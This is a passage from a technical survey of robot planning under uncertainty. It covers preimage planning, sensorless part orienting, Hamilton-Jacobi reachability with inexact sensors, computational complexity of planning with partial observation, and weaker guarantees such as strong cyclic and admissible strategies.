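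The result depends on keeping all the preimages at each stage. In one of Mason's examples, a point robot has to reach the top of a hill without a position sensor. It can move down until it touches the hill, use the contact to tell which slope it is on, and then climb that slope. A planner that considers only one intermediate goal at a time misses this plan, because the robot can't know beforehand which slope it will reach.

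Requiring a bounded plan also excludes some strategies that always succeed. A robot that doesn't know whether a hole is to its left or right, or how far away it is, can sweep back and forth over ever greater distances. It always finds the hole, but no fixed number of sweeps is enough for every case. This can't happen in a model with finitely many belief sets, because skipping repeated sets limits the plan's length.

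Mason had not implemented the procedure, and he warned that some of its sets might not be computable. Erdmann then showed that preimages are uncomputable in general, though he considered the environments that make them so unlikely to arise in practice. Even in computable cases, deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists can be extremely hard. The theorem also doesn't show how many useful tasks have such a plan.

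### Using contact instead of sensors

Removing sensors can make planning easier. *Manipulation Planning with Sensing Uncertainty* (LaValle, 2020) points out that a robot with less information may be less certain of the state, but its planner has fewer possible histories to consider. This helps if the robot's actions reduce the uncertainty by themselves.

Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, studies a gripper with two parallel jaws that must turn a flat part to a known orientation. The robot closes the jaws, opens them, turns the gripper and closes them again. Each squeeze rotates the part until the distance between the jaws reaches a local minimum, with at least one edge of the part's convex hull flat against a jaw. All starting angles between two neighbouring maxima of this distance lead to the minimum between them, so one squeeze reduces infinitely many possible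 angles to a few.

A rectangle needs two squeezes. Suppose it is twice as long as it is wide. After the first squeeze, either its long sides or its short sides lie against the jaws. The gripper then turns by 45° and squeezes again. The jaws close on the long sides if those sides start within about 63° of parallel to the jaws, and otherwise on the short sides. After the turn, the long sides are at 45° to the jaws in both cases, so they end up against the jaws. Two orientations half a turn apart remain, and no further squeeze can separate them, because a half turn leaves the gripper's geometry unchanged.

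Goldberg proved that a plan of this kind exists for every part with a polygonal outline, apart from such symmetries. His algorithm works backward and finds the shortest plan for a part with n corners in O(n² log n) time. The proof assumes that the jaws have no friction, the part lies alone between them, motion is slow, and both jaws touch the part at once. Goldberg's extension relaxes the assumption of simultaneous contact, and he notes that a linear bearing on one jaw nearly eliminates friction.

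Pushing can have a similar effect. In *Planning Robust Strategies for Constructing Multi-object Arrangements* (Anders, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2017), a robot assembled one-inch wooden cubes without looking at them. The robot placed each cube with an assumed error of up to 0.2 inches in each direction and 15° in angle, then pushed the cubes against one another and against fixed walls. The planner kept a box of possible positions and angles for each cube and searched forward for pushes that would bring every box inside its target.

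The robot completed 24 of 25 assemblies of two to nine cubes. Anders and colleagues attribute the one failure to a cube that the robot had placed outside the assumed error, which no worst-case guarantee would have covered. Even within the assumed error, their plans lacked a full worst-case guarantee, because the planner predicted the effect of each push with a model trained on simulated pushes. Such a model can underestimate outcomes missing from its training data.

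More recent work on assembly also gives up the worst-case proof. In *Bi-Level Belief Space Search for Compliant Part Mating Under Uncertainty*, Chintalapudi, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2024) write that preimage chaining, which one of them helped invent, "has not scaled to realistic settings". Their planner is meant to achieve a high probability of success. It first uses the geometry of the parts to propose a sequence of contacts, then searches for motions that produce each contact, choosing how stiffly the robot should hold its course and testing every motion in a physics simulator. In the main experiments, it simulated only three possible arrangements of the parts, one centred and one at each extreme of the error.

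On a real arm, with the peg offset by 1 cm to either side, the version with fixed stiffness succeeded in 20 of 20 insertions and the version that adapts stiffness to the local geometry succeeded in 17 of 20. An older planner that doesn't use a contact sequence succeeded in 19 of 20. Twenty trials per method are too few to rank them reliably. The failures occurred because the peg stuck where the simulator had predicted it would slide. Chintalapudi and colleagues suggest assuming more friction when planning. A worst-case proof would need an upper limit on friction, and a higher limit leaves fewer usable directions, as in the peg example.

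### Whether detailed geometry is necessary

Lozano-Perez and colleagues argued that robot programs are so sensitive to geometry and error that each task needs its own program. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies*, a 1989 report from Sandia National Laboratories, disputes this. It cites work on insertion and grasping that suggests force-guided actions can be robust while depending only on the roughest features of the parts. If so, an engineer could develop a small set of such actions and reuse them without computing a preimage for every new part.

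Some evidence supports this view. Chintalapudi and colleagues describe an early device that holds a round peg on an arrangement of springs and reliably inserts it into a hole with a bevelled edge in a single motion. Their own fixed-stiffness planner also had no failures on the real arm, though it still used geometry to choose the contacts.

Harder assemblies seem to need more detail. Chintalapudi and colleagues also simulated a puzzle in which the robot had to align a piece with a rail before sliding it sideways into place. The parts had no bevelled edges, so only a narrow range of forces would fit them together. The older planner ran out of time in three of the four uncertainty settings, while the planner that derived contacts from the geometry found plans in all four.

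The spring-mounted peg works only if its initial error is small enough. A worst-case guarantee needs a bound on that error, and that bound depends on the clearance, the friction and the shape of the edge. A planner could treat the whole insertion as one motion and chain backward from it, but someone would still have to establish the motion's preimage.

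## Reachable sets for continuous motion with an imperfectly known state

Preimage planning chains a few straight motions, each under a single command. A drone or a car has momentum, and its controller can change the command at any moment. For such systems, control engineers compute a backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the robot can be sure of reaching a target under any allowed disturbance. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, assumes that the robot always knows its state. Sensor error makes the problem much harder, and most practical methods give up some accuracy to keep it solvable.

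### Working backward when the state is known

If the robot moves in steps, Bertsekas and Rhodes find the set by alternating two operations. Take a robot on a line with

x' = x + u + w,

where x is its position in metres, the command u is at most 0.5 m in either direction and the disturbance w at most 0.02 m. The robot must finish within 0.06 m of zero. Nature adds w after the robot has chosen u, so the robot has to aim at a point from which no disturbance can push it out of the goal. This shrinks the target from a radius of 0.06 m to 0.04 m. The robot can aim at the smaller target from anywhere within 0.54 m of zero, which is the reachable set for one move. Shrinking that set by 0.02 m and enlarging it by 0.5 m gives a radius of 1.02 m for two moves.

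If some states are forbidden, the planner removes them from each set before going another step back. The result is the reach-avoid set, from which the robot can reach the goal without entering a forbidden state.

The order of moves matters here. If nature had to reveal w first, the robot could cancel it and stop exactly at zero.

In continuous time, a value function replaces the sequence of sets. It starts from a function J(x) that is negative inside the target, zero on its boundary and positive outside, such as |x| − 0.06. The value V(x, t) is what J will be at the final time T if the robot starts from x at time t and both sides play as well as possible, the robot to make J small and nature to make it large. The robot can force its way into the target exactly when V(x, t) is zero or less. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional,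 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, define it as

V(x, t) = sup over δ of inf over u of J(x(T)).

Here u is the robot's command signal from t to T, and δ is nature's strategy, a rule that turns this signal into a disturbance signal. The strategy must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two command signals agree up to some moment, the resulting disturbances must too. The disturbance can therefore depend on the robot's present command but not on its future ones.

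The value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, t) = 0, with V(x, T) = J(x) and

H(x, p, t) = min over u of max over d of p · f(x, u, d, t).

The function f gives the velocity of the state under command u and disturbance d. The gradient ∇V, written p in the second line, points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so p · f is the rate at which the motion changes V. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the robot picks u to lower it most and d takes the value that raises it most. The equation makes H and the time derivative of V cancel, so V stays constant along the motion when u and d are chosen this way. A computer solves the equation backward in time, starting from J at the final time. The best command at each state is the one that lowers V fastest.

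Suppose dx/dt = u + d, with u at most 1 m/s and d at most 0.5 m/s in either direction. Then H = −|p| + 0.5|p| = −0.5|p|, so the robot can close in on the target at 0.5 m/s against the worst disturbance. With two seconds left, the reachable set of the 0.06 m goal extends to 1.06 m. If the disturbance could reach 1.5 m/s, H would be +0.5|p|, and the set would shrink backward in time, vanishing 0.12 seconds before the end.

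The order of moves makes no difference in this example because u and d contribute separate terms to the velocity, as in the systems Sharpless and colleagues study. The order can matter when u and d interact. For example, if dx/dt = u · d and each side can choose only −1 or 1, whoever chooses second decides the direction of travel.

For safety, the avoid set contains the states from which nature can drive the robot into a forbidden region whatever the robot commands. For guarantees based on approximate sets to hold, the approximate reach set must lie inside the true one, and the approximate avoid set must contain the true one.

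The equation above covers states from which the robot can be in the target exactly at time T. To count earlier arrivals as well, the slides *Introduction to Reachability to Share* replace H with min{0, H} for a system without disturbances, which in effect freezes the robot once it enters the target. This suits a robot that knows its state and can stop on arrival.

### A positioning task with an inexact sensor

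Suppose the robot with x' = x + u + w now has a sensor whose reading y is always within 0.05 m of x. This bound is hard to establish if the sensor is a camera. The disturbance w is still at most 0.02 m, but the command u can now be any size. The robot can start anywhere within a metre of zero.

A simple rule is u = −y. If y = x + v, the new position is

x' = x − (x + v) + w = w − v,

so the robot is within 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 m of zero after every move.

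If nature always returns a reading of zero, a cleverer rule can guarantee a smaller final distance from zero. After one such reading, the belief set runs from −0.05 m to 0.05 m. If the robot moves 0.07 m to the right, the set runs from 0 to 0.14 m, and another reading of zero cuts it to 0 to 0.05 m. A move of 0.025 m to the left then leaves the robot within 0.045 m of zero.

Nature does better by reporting the midpoint of the current belief set. This reading leaves any belief set at least 0.10 m wide exactly 0.10 m wide, whatever the robot did before, and the next disturbance widens it to 0.14 m. The set is then too wide to fit in a goal of radius 0.06 m, which is 0.12 m wide.

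Stopping right after a reading, before the next disturbance, doesn't help either. The reading can be 0.02 m beyond the midpoint, on the side away from zero. The belief set is then still 0.10 m wide, but its far end is at least 0.07 m from zero. So no rule can guarantee reaching a goal of radius less than 0.07 m, and u = −y achieves that limit. With a perfect sensor, the limit would be 0.02 m.

The robot is still guaranteed to pass through the smaller goal if it moves across it in steps of 0.05 m, but as on the rail in the previous section, it can't tell when to stop.

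### The value of a belief set

With sensor error, the value has to be a function of the belief set B instead of the state. Let V₀(B) be the largest value of J anywhere in B, since the robot might be at the worst point. For one more move,

Vₙ₊₁(B) = min over u of max over y of Vₙ(B(u, y)),

where B(u, y) is the belief set after command u and reading y. The same recursion gave the number of moves in the corridor, but here it measures how far from the goal the robot may end up.

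The positioning task is easy to solve this way because its belief sets are all intervals. With J(x) = |x|, the value depends only on the interval's width. A robot that knows its starting point exactly can guarantee finishing within 0.02 m of zero after one move, 0.04 m after two, 0.06 m after three and 0.07 m after four or more. It can therefore guarantee the 0.06 m goal after all, if the task takes at most three moves.

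Two numbers describe an interval, but a belief set in a plane can have any outline, and no fixed list of numbers describes every outline. The value function then has infinitely many variables. In *Sub-Optimal Control in Presence of Unobservable Disturbances*, Quincampoix and Veliov (2005) consider a controller that can't measure the state and observes only one of two disturbances. They define the value on sets of possible states and point out that the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation becomes, in essence, infinite-dimensional. They add that the problem is equivalent to a finite-dimensional one in some cases, as it is for the intervals here.

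James and Baras (1996), in *Partially Observed Differential Games, Infinite Dimensional HJI Equations, and Nonlinear H∞ Control*, had already derived such an equation for games in which the controller sees only inexact measurements. They proved that the value function solves it and that the best command depends on the readings only through an "information state". In this branch of control theory, an information state typically gives each possible state a number for how much disturbance would have been needed to produce it, whereas a belief set records only whether disturbances could have produced it. The result justifies splitting a controller into an estimator and a decision rule, but the estimator still has to track an infinite-dimensional object.

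James and Baras also discuss a shortcut called certainty equivalence. The controller finds the possible state that would be worst in the known-state game, taking past readings into account, and acts as if the robot were in that state. This works under certain conditions, including that there is a single worst state. The positioning task has no single worst state, because a robot that knew its position could finish within 0.02 m of zero from anywhere. If the belief set runs from −0.05 to 0.05 m and the robot acts as if it were at 0.05 m, it may finish 0.12 m from zero.

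The same difficulty arises in *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025), where the players know only a probability distribution for the starting state. The value depends on a map from each possible starting state to the state it would have led to by now, and this map is infinite-dimensional. The Hamiltonian averages over the starting states, so a good value doesn't guarantee success from each of them.

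### Adding the sensor error to the disturbance

Engineers usually replace the belief-set problem with one they can compute. The easiest replacement keeps the known-state method, treats the reading as if it were the state and shrinks the goal to allow for the sensor error. In the positioning task, the readings follow

y' = y + u + (w − v + v'),

where v is the error in the old reading and v' the error in the new one. The term in brackets can be as large as 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.12 m, so the robot can only guarantee a reading within 0.12 m of zero. Since the reading may be off by 0.05 m, a guarantee for the true position needs a goal of radius 0.17 m.

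The true limit is 0.07 m. The method loses the other 0.10 m because it counts v' twice, once as a disturbance and once when shrinking the goal, although the robot's position doesn't depend on v'.

A tighter version keeps the true position as the state and bounds how much the sensor error can change the command. With u = −y, an error of 0.05 m changes the command by 0.05 m. Adding this to the disturbance gives a total of 0.07 m, so the bound is no looser than necessary.

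This version works well when the command changes gradually with the sensor reading, but the best commands in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability often change abruptly. In the example with dx/dt = u + d, the robot should head for zero at full speed. Close to zero, a small sensor error can reverse the command from 1 m/s in one direction to 1 m/s in the other, a change of 2 m/s. If the designer adds a disturbance that large everywhere, it always exceeds the robot's top speed, and the calculation gives no guarantee.

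Both versions also leave out earlier readings. If the starting point is known, the robot could finish its first move within 0.02 m of zero without using the sensor, but a rule that uses only the current reading, such as u = −y, still allows an error of 0.07 m.

### A set-valued observer and a tube around the path

A robot can keep some of that information by running a set-valued observer, a program that computes a region guaranteed to contain the belief set. A separate controller keeps the robot inside a tube, a region of fixed size around a planned path. The planner leaves enough room on both sides for the remaining uncertainty.

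In the positioning task, the observer stores an interval and the controller moves the interval's centre to the planned point. In the worst case, the interval extends 0.05 m to either side before the move and 0.07 m after it, so this design also achieves the best possible result.

In more dimensions, the observer has to enclose the belief set in a simpler shape. Bertsekas and Rhodes show that polyhedra allow exact calculation for linear systems, and they approximate other sets with ellipsoids, which lead to linear control laws. Kurzhanski and Varaiya, in *Reachability under State Constraints*, also use ellipsoids to enclose the reachable sets of linear systems with hard limits on the controls and states. Quincampoix and Veliov allow any suitable collection of sets, such as boxes or polyhedra whose faces have fixed directions, and track the smallest tube of such sets that contains every possible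 path. This makes the value function depend on finitely many numbers, and they give a Hamilton-Jacobi inequality for it, which leads to a convergent numerical method.

The guarantee still holds under this simplification because the enclosing set contains every state the robot could be in. It also contains states the robot can't be in, and their number can grow with each step. Suppose the belief set is a square and each step rotates it by 45°. An upright box around the rotated square has sides about 1.41 times as long. If the observer treats every state in that box as possible before the next step, the sides are four times as long after four steps, although the true belief set hasn't grown. New sensor readings shrink the box again, but they may arrive too late to guarantee that the robot can get through a narrow passage.

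*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes the size of the tube before flight by solving a pursuit game. A fast planner uses a simplified model of the vehicle, which the real vehicle has to follow. In the game, the model tries to escape while the real vehicle chases it against the worst-case wind. The tracking error bound is the greatest distance that ever separates them if the real vehicle plays optimally. During flight, the robot enlarges each obstacle by this bound and plans a path around the enlarged obstacles. It can use any controller while it is well inside the tube, but near the edge it must take its command from a table computed in advance. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that follows a three-dimensional path in wind.

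This guarantee assumes that the controller receives the vehicle's true state. If an observer supplies a set of possible states instead, the robot has to switch to the table as soon as any state in that set reaches the edge of the tube. It also needs a command that works for every state in the set. If one possible state is at the left edge and another is at the right edge, the table may give opposite commands for them, so the designer has to compute a wider tube that includes the sensor error.

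FaSTrack also guarantees safety but not task success. If the tracking error bound is 0.4 m, the planner can use only 0.2 m of a 1 m gap between obstacles, and if the bound is 0.5 m or more, it must treat the gap as closed. The vehicle stays safe in both cases, but when the gap is closed, the planner may find no path to the goal.

### A finite model that includes measurement error

A designer can also divide the state space into cells and use the tree search from the corridor example. The resulting finite model, called an abstraction, must include every transition and sensor reading that is possible in reality. A command can lead from cell A to cell B if any state in A could end up in B under some allowed disturbance, and a reading can occur in a cell if any state in that cell could produce it. A winning strategy for the abstraction then also wins on the real robot, because anything that can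 happen to the robot can also happen in the abstraction.

The loss comes from options that nature has only in the abstraction. Suppose the cells in the positioning task are 0.02 m wide and the robot rounds each reading to the nearest cell. A reading can then be up to three cells off, so seven cells remain possible after the worst reading. The disturbance adds one on each side, which makes nine cells, or 0.18 m. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.09 m instead of 0.07 m. Smaller cells bring the result closer to the true limit:

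| Cell width | Possible cells after the worst reading | Possible cells after the next move | Smallest goal radius it can guarantee | Cells in a cube 1 m on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 7 | 9 | 0.09 m | 125,000 |
| 0.01 m | 11 | 15 | 0.075 m | 1 million |
| 0.002 m | 51 | 71 | 0.071 m | 125 million |

The last column shows how much computation greater accuracy requires if the robot moves in three dimensions instead of along a line. The search itself is even harder, because it runs over sets of cells.

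A failed search also proves less here than it did in the corridor, where the finite model represented the problem exactly. With cells 0.02 m wide, the search finds no controller guaranteed to reach a goal of radius 0.08 m, even though u = −y reaches it every time. The designer can try again with smaller cells, but can't tell from the failure alone whether that will help.

### How the cost grows with the number of state variables

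Even without sensor error, grids quickly become too large as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points for each variable, three variables need a million values, six need 10^12 and fifteen need 10^30. A rigid drone has twelve state variables, counting its position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity. Grids are still practical if the dynamics split into smaller independent parts, but many systems don't split this way.

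Sharpless and colleagues compare the alternatives, all for robots that know their state:

| Method | Number of state variables | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Value function on a grid | Up to about 6, or 4 while the robot is running | Success or safety, apart from the grid's rounding error |
| Hopf formula | Up to 4,096, for linear systems only | Safety, and under an extra condition success |
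| Linear envelope | 15 in the test | Safety for nonlinear systems, and under the same condition success |
| Set propagation | More than 100 | Only that some command and some disturbance together lead to the target |
| Learned value function | High-dimensional systems | Nothing without a separate check |

The Hopf formula computes the value at a single state by solving an optimization problem, so it doesn't need a grid. Its answer can be lower than the true value when neither the robot nor the disturbance clearly has more influence over the motion. When checking safety, this error can only cause a false alarm, because the robot is safe where the value is positive. But it can invalidate a proof of success by putting a state in the reachable set when the disturbance can keep the robot out of the goal. A proof of success therefore needs an extra condition, for example that the robot has more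 influence than the disturbance.

Sharpless and colleagues extend the formula to nonlinear systems by treating the error of a linear model as an extra worst-case disturbance. They first use set propagation to enclose every path that could lead to the target. They then calculate the greatest difference between the linear model and the true dynamics in that region, and add a disturbance of that size to the linear game. If the robot wins the linear game despite this disturbance, it also wins the real one.

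Treating the linearization error as a disturbance makes the guaranteed set smaller. The error bound for a standard linearization grows with the square of the distance from the reference path, so over a large region the artificial disturbance may be too strong for the robot to counteract. Dividing the target into pieces reduces this loss, since each piece needs a smaller region. For reaching the target, the designer can combine the results, because a robot that can reach one piece can reach the target. Results for avoiding the target can't be combined this way, because a robot that can avoid each piece separately might still be unable to avoid all of them at once.

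In the test with 15 state variables, five pursuing cars surround a sixth, and the program must decide whether the sixth can avoid capture for one second. Set propagation alone can't rule out capture, because some combination of steering by all six cars leads to it. The linear envelope proves that the sixth car can avoid capture. Computing the whole policy took 0.15 seconds, and evaluating it during the chase took less than a millisecond. This is strong evidence that the method is fast enough to run on a moving robot, but the result concerns safety rather than task success, and it assumes the sixth car knows exactly where the pursuers are.

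Set propagation proves more once the controller is fixed. Because the controller then determines every command, the program can propagate the possible states forward under every allowed disturbance and check that they all end up in the goal. The same method can be used to check a neural controller.

DeepReach, a method published in 2021, uses deep learning to approximate the value function. Sharpless and colleagues class it as non-conservative, meaning it may classify a state as winning when it isn't. Testing a learned value function at random states could support a probabilistic claim, but a worst-case guarantee requires a bound on the function's error at every state.

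Sensor error tightens all these limits because describing a belief set takes more numbers than describing a state. A box needs a centre and a width for each state variable, so with three variables it needs six numbers, about as many as a grid can handle. An ellipsoid with three variables needs nine. For the twelve variables of a drone, a box needs 24 numbers and an ellipsoid needs 90.

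## When no guaranteed plan exists or none can be computed

A planner may fail to find a guaranteed plan for two reasons. The search may run out of time, in which case a plan may still exist and more computing time can help. Or no guaranteed plan may exist, often because the sensor gives the robot too little information. In that case, the designer needs a better sensor, a different task or a weaker guarantee.

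### How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists

If a planner describes the state with n yes-or-no variables, there are 2^n states and about 2^(2^n) belief sets. Five variables give 32 states and about 4.3 billion belief sets, and ten give 1,024 states and more than 10^308 belief sets.

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, classified the difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists when the robot may start in any of several states:

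| What the robot can observe | Every action has one outcome | Actions can have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in n, the length of the problem's description. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, EXP allows exponential time, and 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) steps. Each problem in the table is complete for its class, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Some problems in 2-EXP provably need doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can be fast on every case of planning with partial observation and uncertain outcomes.

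The difficulty has two sources. If the robot can't observe the whole state, the planner has to work with belief sets, which takes exponentially more memory. If the robot can also observe which of several outcomes occurred, the plan needs a branch for each. Deciding whether such a plan exists means alternating between checking that some action works and checking that every outcome works, as in the tree search. With exponential memory, an alternating machine can solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP. A robot without sensors has no readings to branch on, so its problem stays in EXPSPACE, which fits LaValle's observation that removing sensors can make planning easier.

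Rintanen's proof shows how much a plan may have to keep track of. It turns a computation on an exponentially long memory tape into a planning task whose state describes only one cell of the tape. Nature picks that cell at the start, and the robot can't observe which one it is. At each step, the robot has to choose an action that matches the symbol at the current position on the tape. If it chooses wrongly, the plan fails in the case where nature picked the cell at that position. Because the plan has to succeed in every case, it can reach the goal only by carrying out the whole computation correctly.

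The problem is easier if every action has only one outcome. Each starting state then leads to a single state at each step, so the belief sets across all branches at that step together contain no more states than the starting set. If there is also only one starting state, the robot always knows where it is, and the problem is in PSPACE regardless of what the robot can observe.

These results describe the hardest cases. The MBP planner solved large benchmarks, and Goldberg's method for orienting flat parts takes polynomial time. But the general problem is even harder for continuous motion, where Erdmann showed that preimages can be uncomputable.

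Accepting a plan that might fail doesn't always make planning easier, since no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 1/2. According to Rintanen, adding a measure such as expected cost also makes the problem undecidable, even if the plan must still reach its goal with certainty.

### When the search runs out of time

If a tree search for a worst-case guarantee stops early, it may have solved many belief sets but not the starting one. The engineer then has neither a guaranteed plan nor proof that none exists.

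Planners that maximize expected reward can get more from an unfinished search. Barenboim and Indelman, in *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees*, study partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models in which actions and readings have known probabilities and the robot collects rewards. Their planner examines only some of the possible states and readings, and calculates how much the rest could change the result. If it leaves out readings but no states, the error in a plan's estimated value is at most

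R × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … ],

where R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and pₜ is the probability that all the readings up to step t are among those examined. If R is 1 and the probabilities for three steps are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94, the error is at most 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.10.

Barenboim and Indelman also derive upper and lower bounds on the best possible value. If the lower bound for one action is above the upper bounds for all the others, the robot can choose that action without finishing the search. These bounds hold with certainty, whereas those of many earlier planners hold only with high probability or after an unlimited search. But they bound an average, so they don't show that any particular run will succeed.

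### When the sensor gives too little information

In the corridor without walls, three neighbouring cells can produce the same reading forever, so no guaranteed plan exists. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) address a similar question about average performance by calculating an upper limit on the expected reward that any controller can achieve with a given sensor.

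For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the best average reward the robot can get from one fixed action without using the sensor. The second, I, is the mutual information between the reading and the state, which measures how much a reading tells the robot about the state on average. The limit is the largest p for which

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

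The left side grows as p rises above q, so a robot needs an informative sensor to do much better than its best fixed action. Suppose a part is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sensor indicates the correct door 90% of the time. Then q is 0.5, I is about 0.37 with natural logarithms, and the limit on p is exactly 0.9. The robot reaches this limit by always choosing the door the sensor indicates.

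For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the limit repeatedly, working backward from the last step. One of their examples has five cells in a row: two ordinary cells, the goal, another ordinary cell and a lava cell. The robot starts in a random cell other than the lava. Over five time steps, it earns 1 for each step at the goal and 0.1 for each in an ordinary cell. The moves left, right, right bring it to the goal from every start, with an average total reward of 3.425. If the sensor reports cells at random, the calculated limit is 3.5, so no controller can do much better than this fixed plan. A robot that could see its position would average 4.1.

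The lava example also shows why this isn't a limit on worst-case success. The sensor gives no information, which slows the robot, but the fixed plan still reaches the goal in every case.

In another example, a robot has to choose one of ten preset motions to get past six randomly placed obstacles. It earns 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of success. Majumdar and colleagues calculated, with 95% confidence, that no controller can exceed 0.79 with a depth sensor that measures distance along five rays. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieved about 0.86, so the 50-ray sensor is better for this task, whatever controller is used with the five-ray one.

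When the reward records only success or failure, a limit below 1 also shows that no plan is guaranteed to succeed for every layout and reading in the model, because such a plan would succeed with probability 1. A limit of 1 doesn't prove that a guaranteed plan exists. The method also needs an accurate probability model of the sensor and a finite list of actions.

### Weaker promises on the circular track

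On the circular track with exact moves and a sensor error of 0, 1 or 2, no guaranteed plan takes the robot from station 0 or 2 to station 1. The robot can still keep several weaker promises:

| Promise | Plan | What is certain | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success unless failures recur for ever | Wait for a reading other than 2, then make the right move | The robot reaches station 1 if such a reading ever arrives | A time limit |
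| Success or recognised failure | Do the same, but report failure after five readings of 2 | The robot either reaches station 1 or correctly reports failure | Certainty of finishing the task |
| Main goal and backup goal | Take one reading, then move +1 after a 0 or 1 and −1 after a 2, 3 or 4 | The robot reaches station 1 if the sensor is exact, and otherwise station 1 or 2 | Knowing which station it reached |
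| Expected performance over a set of models | Wait for up to five readings, as in the second plan | The probability of success is at least 31/32 if readings are independent and each is a 2 with probability at most 1/2 | Certainty in a single run |

### Trying again and recognising failure

Planning researchers call the first kind of plan "strong cyclic". Rintanen's definition requires that, from every situation the plan can lead to, some possible course of events still reaches the goal. The plan can contain loops but no dead ends. Examples are rolling a die until it shows a six and waiting on the circular track, where an informative reading is still possible after any number of 2s.

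This definition uses no probabilities, but in practice the guarantee depends on failures not being permanent. For example, a sensor with a fixed offset can keep the robot waiting forever. Allowing loops also does not make planning easier in the hardest cases, since Rintanen proved that the problem remains 2-EXP-complete.

Donald's error detection and recovery strategies allow a plan to fail, provided the robot always recognises the failure. They suit tasks that may turn out to be impossible. Suppose a peg is 20 mm wide and manufacturing errors leave the hole anywhere from 19.9 to 21 mm wide. No plan can guarantee insertion, because the peg doesn't fit the smallest holes. But if the robot can measure the peg's final height accurately enough, it can tell whether the peg went in and ask for another part if it didn't. The position sensor in Erdmann's straight-down insertion was too coarse for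 this.

A robot that reports failure immediately would also satisfy this promise, so a designer has to forbid it from giving up while it could still succeed in the time allowed. After five readings of 2 on the circular track, the robot could still guess and command −1, which would take it to station 1 if it had started at station 2. This gives it another chance to succeed, but if later readings are also 2, it can't tell whether it did.

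### Doing one's best when a person can interfere

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a person who can undo the robot's work. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies this problem for robots that always know the state, so its results don't cover sensor error. One strategy dominates another if it never costs more, whatever the person does, and sometimes costs less. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

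The same comparison applies when nature is the opponent. Suppose the robot on the circular track has time for only one reading and one move, and the reading is 2. Moving +1 succeeds from station 0 and moving −1 succeeds from station 2, so neither dominates the other. Both dominate standing still, which never succeeds, so admissibility rules out standing still but doesn't determine which way to move.

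A robot following an admissible strategy can give up a guarantee of success that it could have had. Suppose a robot has 11 minutes to deliver a part. A long route always takes 10 minutes. A short route takes 2 minutes if it is clear, but 12 if a person blocks it and the robot has to turn back. Each route is faster in one of the two cases, so both are admissible, but only the long one guarantees delivery on time. Muvvala and colleagues therefore define admissible winning strategies, which must also keep success certain once the robot reaches a position where it can guarantee it, and prove that such a strategy always exists. If the robot never reaches such a position, the strategy only has to be admissible.

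A robot could also minimize regret, which is how much longer its choice took than the best choice would have taken in hindsight. The largest possible regret is 12 − 10 = 2 minutes for the short route and 10 − 2 = 8 minutes for the long route. A robot that minimizes its largest regret therefore takes the short route and may miss the deadline. CU Boulder's news article *Robot regret* presents the research by Muvvala and colleagues in terms of regret, but their paper leaves regret-minimizing strategies to future work.

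In one example, a robot arm has to build an arch while a person can return any block to its original place. No strategy guarantees completion, so the robot keeps trying. The top can be a box or a cylinder, and moving the cylinder costs twice as much. A robot that also limits its worst-case cost chooses the box. The example doesn't show how often people would let the robot finish.

*Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) adds an order of priorities. If the robot can guarantee success, it chooses the guaranteed strategy with the lowest cost if the person cooperates. If it can't, it tries to avoid every state from which the task would be impossible, while keeping some path to the goal open. This guarantees safety but not success. If the robot can't guarantee safety either, it assumes that the person won't deliberately ruin the task.

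Muvvala and Lahijanian tested these rules on a robot arm that had to arrange three objects. At the start, a person could move a necessary object out of the arm's reach. The robot took a chance and grasped that object first, and could then prevent the task from becoming impossible. The model had 22,545 states, and the slowest of the four main calculations took about 24 seconds. They warn that the last rule can make the robot too optimistic.

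### A backup goal for unreliable readings

Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, look for a single strategy that achieves a main goal if all readings are correct and a backup goal even if some are wrong. The designer specifies which inputs may be unreliable. The robot doesn't need a monitor to detect errors and trigger the backup behaviour.

To apply the third plan to the circular track, suppose station 0 is in a walkway where the robot must not stop. If the sensor is exact, a reading of 2 means the robot is at station 2, and the command −1 takes it to station 1. If the robot is actually at station 0, the same command takes it to station 2, which is not the main goal but is clear of the walkway. Hagemeier and colleagues set a stricter requirement than the one in this example, because they allow an unreliable input to be wrong by any amount.

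In one example, a hiker's main goal is to eat every edible berry along a trail, but the hiker may not recognise the poisonous ones. The backup goal is to finish the trail healthy. If a medicinal herb grows along the trail, the hiker can achieve both goals by eating all the berries, collecting the herb and taking it after the last berry. Eating only the berries that look safe and ignoring the herb would achieve the main goal but not the backup goal. If there is no herb, the hiker may have no strategy that achieves both.

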